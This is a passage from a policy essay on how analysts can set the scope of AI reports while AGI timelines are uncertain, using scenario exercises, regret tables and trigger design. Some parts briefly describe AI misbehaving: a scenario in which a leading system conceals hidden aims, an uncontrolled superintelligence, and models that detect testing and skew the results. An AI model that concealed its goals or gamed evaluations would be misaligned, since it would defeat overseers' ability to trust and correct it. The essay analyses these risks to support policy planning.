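These cases suggest a safer way to leave AGI out of an analysis of AI, though they can't show whether it should be left out. In the British case, an expert committee declined to give an estimate, but a small number ended up in its place. An analyst who leaves out AGI can avoid this by writing "not assessed" where readers would otherwise see zero, and by giving the reason.

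Exercise Alice and TEPCO's calculation show that someone also has to be responsible for acting on a warning. If no official has to respond to a report, critics could succeed in adding a chapter on AGI that describes loss of control in detail and still change little or nothing.

*Reflections* recommends writing down the assumptions behind a decision and asking Alexander's question about each: what evidence would make us change course, and to what? In 1976, the programme's planners assumed, among other things, that one dose per person would be enough and that they would need no new law on liability. Both assumptions proved wrong within months. An AI analyst might write down the assumption that no system can yet carry out a month-long research project unaided, and name the test result that would reopen the question.

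The scope of an analysis also needs an expiry date. The UK was still using its unrevised 2011 pandemic strategy when Covid-19 arrived, although officials had noted in 2018 and 2019 that it needed a "refresh". Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that such documents should state when they expire. Hallett recommends a full reassessment at least every three years. That would be far too slow for AI, because METR's time horizons would double ten times between reviews at their recent pace.

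## How can an analyst set the scope while experts disagree?

An analyst can write usefully about AI policy without settling when AGI will arrive. One way is to describe several futures, some with AGI and some without, and look for plans that do tolerably well in most of them. Another is to recommend a plan for one future and state in advance what evidence would justify switching plans. Governments have tried the first approach several times since 2023 but have much less experience with the second.

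### Three scenario exercises

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met for a day in Ottawa to discuss what AI might mean for national security by 2030. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, hosted the meeting with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, explains that the organisers built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how capable AI becomes (five levels), whether people can control it (yes or no), and how many developers are in the lead (many, two or one). These give 30 combinations, from which the organisers chose five.

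| Scenario for 2030 | What AI is like | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little more capable than today, but more reliable | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many computer tasks, but not AGI | Economic disruption and gradual disempowerment | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence under the control of two or more rivals | War | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
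| Hyperpower | Superintelligence under the control of one company or government | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make it serve everyone |
| Rogue superintelligence | Superintelligence that nobody controls | Human extinction | Cooperate to stop anyone from building it |

The organisers favoured extreme scenarios because officials usually neglect them. No scenario stops at AGI, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect that people could run many fast copies of an AGI and reach superintelligence almost immediately, though this forecast is disputed. They also doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence by 2030, but they included two scenarios in which someone does because some companies and policymakers are hoping for it.

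The main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance would make it irresponsible to have no plan. The design of the exercise partly explains that finding, since three of the five scenarios included superintelligence and participants were therefore unlikely to decide that it wasn't worth discussing.

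Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort policies into "no regrets" actions, such as better detection of new pathogens, which would help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", such as an agreement to prevent the creation of superintelligence, which matter mainly in one. They think a government may have to carry out both kinds as soon as possible, at what they consider a relatively modest cost, instead of taking the more cautious course of only preparing the bets. But some of the bets conflict, so a government could draft them all but couldn't follow them all at once. The bets for the AI Stall scenario include removing regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption, while those for the Precarious Precipice scenario include international limits on overall adoption, if needed.

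The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) made its first AI scenarios in 2023. *Future risks of frontier AI*, a companion paper the UK government produced that year, explains why it did not organise its analysis around AGI. The danger from a model depends on what it can do and how people use it, and a model could be very dangerous while still lagging behind people at some tasks. The experts consulted also disagreed about when AGI would arrive, with answers ranging from 2025 to 2070, or never. Many experts thought an existential threat from future systems was highly unlikely, but the paper found too little evidence to rule one out. GO-Science could therefore consider the gravest danger associated with AGI without relying on the concept.

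More than 70 experts helped with the 2023 scenarios. GO-Science identified five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. It removed the combinations whose outcomes made no sense together, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

By June 2026 AI had changed so much that GO-Science replaced the set with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five futures. In two, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In another two, it matches most people at most of these tasks, and in the last, called Take-Off, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The leading system in Take-Off has acquired hidden aims during training and conceals them well, and people dismiss the warning signs because they are racing China. The glossary defines AGI as human-level performance or better at most cognitive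 tasks. Three of the five futures meet that definition, though only Take-Off would meet a stricter one.

Even in GO-Science's slowest scenarios, AI is substantially more capable in 2030 than it was in 2026. A department that used this set would therefore never consider a stall in AI progress, which the Canadians included.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) ran a narrower exercise in December 2025 with about 50 economists, AI experts and members of its own staff. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two scenarios, which differ only in how quickly people adopt AI. Both assume that by the early 2030s AI can perform a wide range of mental and manual tasks. The participants first worked out what would happen if governments changed nothing and then discussed how governments might respond.

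In the fast scenario, people who lose their jobs struggle to repay their loans, which puts pressure on banks. In the slow one, licensing rules and unions protect older workers, so younger workers are more likely to lose their jobs. Governments could collect less in wage taxes just as they need to spend more on welfare. The participants discussed taxing capital more heavily and making social insurance depend less on having a job.

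A finance ministry could start studying those reforms without a view on when AGI will arrive. The Congressional Budget Office had assumed AI would have a small effect, whereas the IMF assumed very capable AI and asked what would follow. Because of the IMF's assumption, the participants didn't have to argue about the technology, but they also couldn't examine what the reforms would cost if AI stopped improving.

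### Choosing the scenario you like

GO-Science declared the likelihood of its scenarios out of scope. One objection is that ministers can then plan for whichever scenario suits them and truthfully say that they are following official guidance. A minister who doesn't want to spend money on AGI can choose Slow Burn, the slowest scenario, and one who wants emergency powers can choose Take-Off.

The UK health department has already used three of the five scenarios. It assumed high AI capability and dropped the two slow ones. This was sensible, because it wanted to find out where the health and care system would come under most strain. But the department can't use the remaining three to work out how much it would waste by preparing for advanced AI that didn't arrive.

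Readers may also infer probabilities that nobody intended. Three of the five Canadian scenarios involve superintelligence, but that does not make it 60% likely. The slower scenario in the IMF exercise is named "baseline diffusion", which makes it sound like the expected one, although Barhoumi and colleagues warn that policymakers can't assume any single baseline future.

GO-Science replies that under deep uncertainty people don't know even the range of possible outcomes, so calculating probabilities won't resolve the uncertainty. That is a fair reason not to give each scenario a precise probability, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each one. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most strategies will work in only some, so people have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

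One partial remedy is to test every plan against all the scenarios and publish its worst result along with its best. Another is to calculate the break-even probability, which is how likely a scenario would have to be to change the decision.

### Robust decision making

Analysts usually begin by agreeing on probabilities and then look for the plan that does best on average. Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed for long-range problems such as water supply, reverses the order. The analysts start with a plan and use a computer model to test it in many possible futures, often thousands. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails and try to improve it. Finally, they ask how probable those conditions would have to be to make a different plan better.

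This order helps when people disagree about AGI, because they need to agree only on what each plan would do in each future. They can leave the argument about probabilities until the end, when they may find that it doesn't affect the choice.

Suppose a government is choosing between three plans. The losses below are invented numbers that could be in billions of pounds, and they include the cost of each plan. A plan's "regret" in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss any of the three plans would have produced in that future.

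| Plan | Loss without AGI | Loss with AGI | Regret without AGI | Regret with AGI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term preparation only | 10 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Mainly AGI preparation | 25 | 40 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Both, with triggers | 13 | 50 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

If AGI comes, a government that prepared only for the near term loses 100. With the best plan it would have lost 40, so its regret is 60. The mixed plan isn't the best in either future, but its regret is never more than 10.

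To bring in probability, let p be the chance that AGI arrives in the period the plan covers. The expected losses are:

Near-term preparation only: 10 + 90p

Mainly AGI preparation: 25 + 15p

Both, with triggers: 13 + 37p

The mixed plan beats near-term preparation when 13 + 37p is less than 10 + 90p, which is when p is above 3/53, or about 6%. It beats AGI preparation when 13 + 37p is less than 25 + 15p, which is when p is below 12/22, or about 55%. Two people who put the chance of AGI arriving in time at 10% and 50% should therefore choose the same plan. Of the forecasts discussed earlier for the period before 2028 or 2029, Erdil's 20% is within this range, but Legg's 65% is above it.

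The result depends on the mixed plan being cheap. The next table shows the outcomes with and without AGI if the plan costs more than expected.

| Extra cost of the mixed plan | Its largest regret | Chance of AGI at which it has the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6% to 55% |
| 3 | 13 | 11% to 41% |
| 5 | 15 | 15% to 32% |
| 8 | 18 | None |

With an extra cost of 5, the mixed plan's largest regret equals that of AGI preparation. With an extra cost of 8, the mixed plan is not the best choice at any probability. Advice to do a little of everything can sound prudent even when it wastes money, so an analyst who gives it should show what it would cost.

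A very cautious government might minimise its worst loss instead of its largest regret, and so choose AGI preparation (40) over the mixed plan (50). A well-known weakness of comparing regrets is that the result depends on which other plans are on the list. If somebody proposes a crash programme that loses 60 without AGI but only 20 with it, the mixed plan's largest regret rises from 10 to 30, while that of AGI preparation rises from 15 to 20. AGI preparation then looks better, although neither plan has changed. The range from 6% to 55% stays the same, so it is a safer basis for the final choice.

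The losses if AGI comes are the least certain numbers. Nobody has measured whether preparing for AGI would reduce them from 100 to 40. If it didn't reduce them at all, preparing only for the near term would be the best plan however likely AGI was, because the other plans would only add costs.

### Paying to keep options open

Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose a strategy close to the mixed plan in their April 2026 essay *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and spend money on building the ability to regulate it well later. They assume there is a real possibility that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. They also assume that nobody yet knows what its risks will be or how to reduce them, and that its military uses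 will make some government oversight inevitable.

Much of the programme concerns information. Developers would report sensitive safety findings to a government agency in confidence and publish the rest. Independent auditors would check whether companies followed their own safety policies. The law would protect employees who warned officials about a serious danger. Governments would test models themselves, hire more experts than they currently need, and perhaps keep a reserve of industry specialists to call on in an emergency.

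Winter and Bullock argue that this would hardly burden companies. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. By contrast, rules written for a predicted technology can fail quickly. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once.

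The strategy is "radical" because they would spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on it. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over. Large stakes alone don't establish this, because it also depends on how large the benefit would be. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend on a very large risk can be zero if the money achieves too little. The case for cheap reporting rules and good testers doesn't need this argument and is much easier to accept.

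One objection to the essay is that officials with more power to regulate will find more reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their measures give governments knowledge rather than power, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They leave out a large expansion of emergency powers because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. That fear is reasonable, but without those powers an agency could discover that a company was about to do something extremely dangerous and have no legal way to stop it.

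People who want a ban on superintelligence may think this approach is too weak. Winter and Bullock reply that they should support it anyway while they campaign for more, because a ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

### Testing a plan against a detailed story

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends a test that is much simpler than robust decision making. Anyone who proposes a policy for advanced AI should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next. The group thinks many proposals would fail this test.

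For example, somebody might suggest retraining workers who lose their jobs to AGI, because retraining was the response to earlier kinds of automation. If they write a scenario in which displaced office workers learn manual trades, they have to say how long AI takes to design robots that can do those jobs too, and whether there are enough of the jobs to begin with. Similarly, somebody who wants America to beat China to AGI has to describe what America would do with its lead. It could sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China access or simply enjoy the economic growth, and these would lead to very different outcomes.

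The group found a mistake in its own work this way. While writing a story in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, it realised that neither country would have the technology to check that the other was complying. It revised the story to include a crash programme to develop that technology, and its views on what governments should do first changed as a result.

Laws that make developers pay for harm their AI causes are another example. In a story set in 2027, an American company suspects that its most advanced system is misaligned and must decide whether to keep using it for research, with a Chinese rival only two months behind. Liability might have discouraged some risky releases earlier, but it does little to settle that decision. AI Futures Project accepts that such laws could work well against misuse or as part of a larger package.

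GO-Science's scenarios are deliberately broad so that any department can use them, while a detailed story tests one proposal closely. But a story follows only one path and doesn't show which parts its author considers likely, and people tend to think an event more probable once they have imagined it vividly. The group therefore advises testing a policy against several stories. One of the group's readers objected to its habit of asking whether every government in the story is pursuing its own interests, because real leaders sometimes act out of pride or on a whim.

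The group says that even a one-page story is better than none. An analyst whose report excludes AGI could write a page on each main recommendation, describing what would happen to it if AGI arrived halfway through the period the report covers.

### Triggers and how they fail

The mixed plan in the example works only if its triggers work. Each trigger needs a measurement, a threshold, someone to take the measurement, a deadline for publishing it, and an official with the power to carry out an agreed response. Winter and Bullock recommend a legal version called an "if-then commitment", a rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs.

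**Late measurement.** A threshold has to be low enough to leave time for the response. If a capability doubles at a steady rate, then:

Trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(total delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose officials want new rules in force before AI can complete software projects that take a skilled person three months, or about 500 hours. Evaluators need four months to publish a result and legislators need two years to act, so the total delay is 28 months. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's time horizon would grow about 220-fold during that delay. The process would therefore have to start when the horizon was a little over two hours. AI had passed that level by February 2026, when METR's estimate was about 12 hours. Even with a doubling time of seven months, the process would have to start at about 31 hours, barely above the 27-hour horizon that was the longest METR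 reported in November 2026.

If officials already had the legal power to respond within two months, the total delay would be six months. The trigger could then be about 160 hours, or a month of work, even at the faster rate. Passing a law in advance therefore gains far more time than measuring AI slightly sooner. The 500-hour danger level is only an illustration, since nobody knows what time horizon would be dangerous.

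METR's 95% confidence interval for that February estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a government had set its trigger at 40 hours, a company could have argued that its model was far below the threshold, while a critic could have argued that it might already be above it. Officials can reduce such disputes by deciding beforehand whose measurement counts and whether to use the central estimate or the top of the range.

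"The arrival of AGI" would make an especially poor trigger. The UK government warned in 2023 that people would probably dispute whether any given system qualified, because experts define AGI differently. It also noted that there were no universally agreed ways to measure particularly dangerous characteristics. A specific ability, such as completing a month-long project unaided, can be tested, although models that detect they are being tested could still produce misleading results.

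A clear threshold can also become outdated. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another one to change the figure. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, which is faster but gives more power to unelected officials.

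Nobody may be responsible for acting, as happened after Exercise Alice. If an evaluator published an alarming result, every agency might assume that responding was another agency's job. Even if one agency were responsible, its officials might hesitate to impose a costly measure based on one reading. A legislature could help by approving a limited response in advance, such as a halt to using the model for AI research. The halt would end after 60 days unless legislators voted to extend it. The legislature could also treat a company's failure to supply a reading on time as crossing the threshold, so that companies couldn't avoid the trigger by withholding data.

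Unreliable triggers can change which plan is best. Suppose the mixed plan loses 90 with AGI, instead of 50, if the triggers fail. With a 50% chance of failure, its average loss with AGI is 70, and it has the lowest expected loss only if the chance of AGI is between about 9% and 29%. People who expect AGI soon and distrust governments to respond in time therefore have good reason to prefer preparing for it now.

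### What to state when a report excludes AGI

Some analysts will still leave AGI out of their reports, often for good reasons. They should then state what they have excluded, using a definition and a date. "Long-term risks" is too vague, and even "AGI" could cover three of GO-Science's scenarios or only one, depending on the definition. They should also give the reason, because an exclusion based on a forecast can go out of date, unlike one based on a legal mandate. If the reason is a limited remit, readers should not conclude that the analysts judged the danger to be small.

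The hardest part of the scope statement is explaining how the conclusions would change if the excluded scenario happened. The analyst can mark which recommendations would still be sound, which they would withdraw and which they can't judge. This takes some thought about AGI, but no estimate of when it will arrive. In the same statement, the analyst should name whoever is studying what the report omits, or acknowledge that nobody is, and give a date for reviewing the scope, a trigger for reviewing it sooner and the person responsible.

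A fictional education ministry might write:

> This report covers the use of AI in schools until the end of 2031. The ministry considered systems available in December 2026 and the improvements it expects by 2031. It did not assess artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of cognitive tasks, or any more capable system. The minister asked for advice on current products, and the ministry lacks the expertise to assess AGI. It has not concluded that AGI is unlikely or harmless. If AGI arrived before 2032, the forecast of how many teachers schools will need would be unreliable, and the ministry would withdraw its advice to sign five-year contracts for tutoring software. Its advice on protecting pupils' data would stand. The ministry cannot say how the school curriculum should change in that case. The national AI safety institute studies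 loss of control, but the ministry knows of no public body studying what AGI would mean for schools. The chief analyst will review this scope by 30 June 2027, or within 30 days if METR estimates that AI can complete month-long software projects at least half the time.
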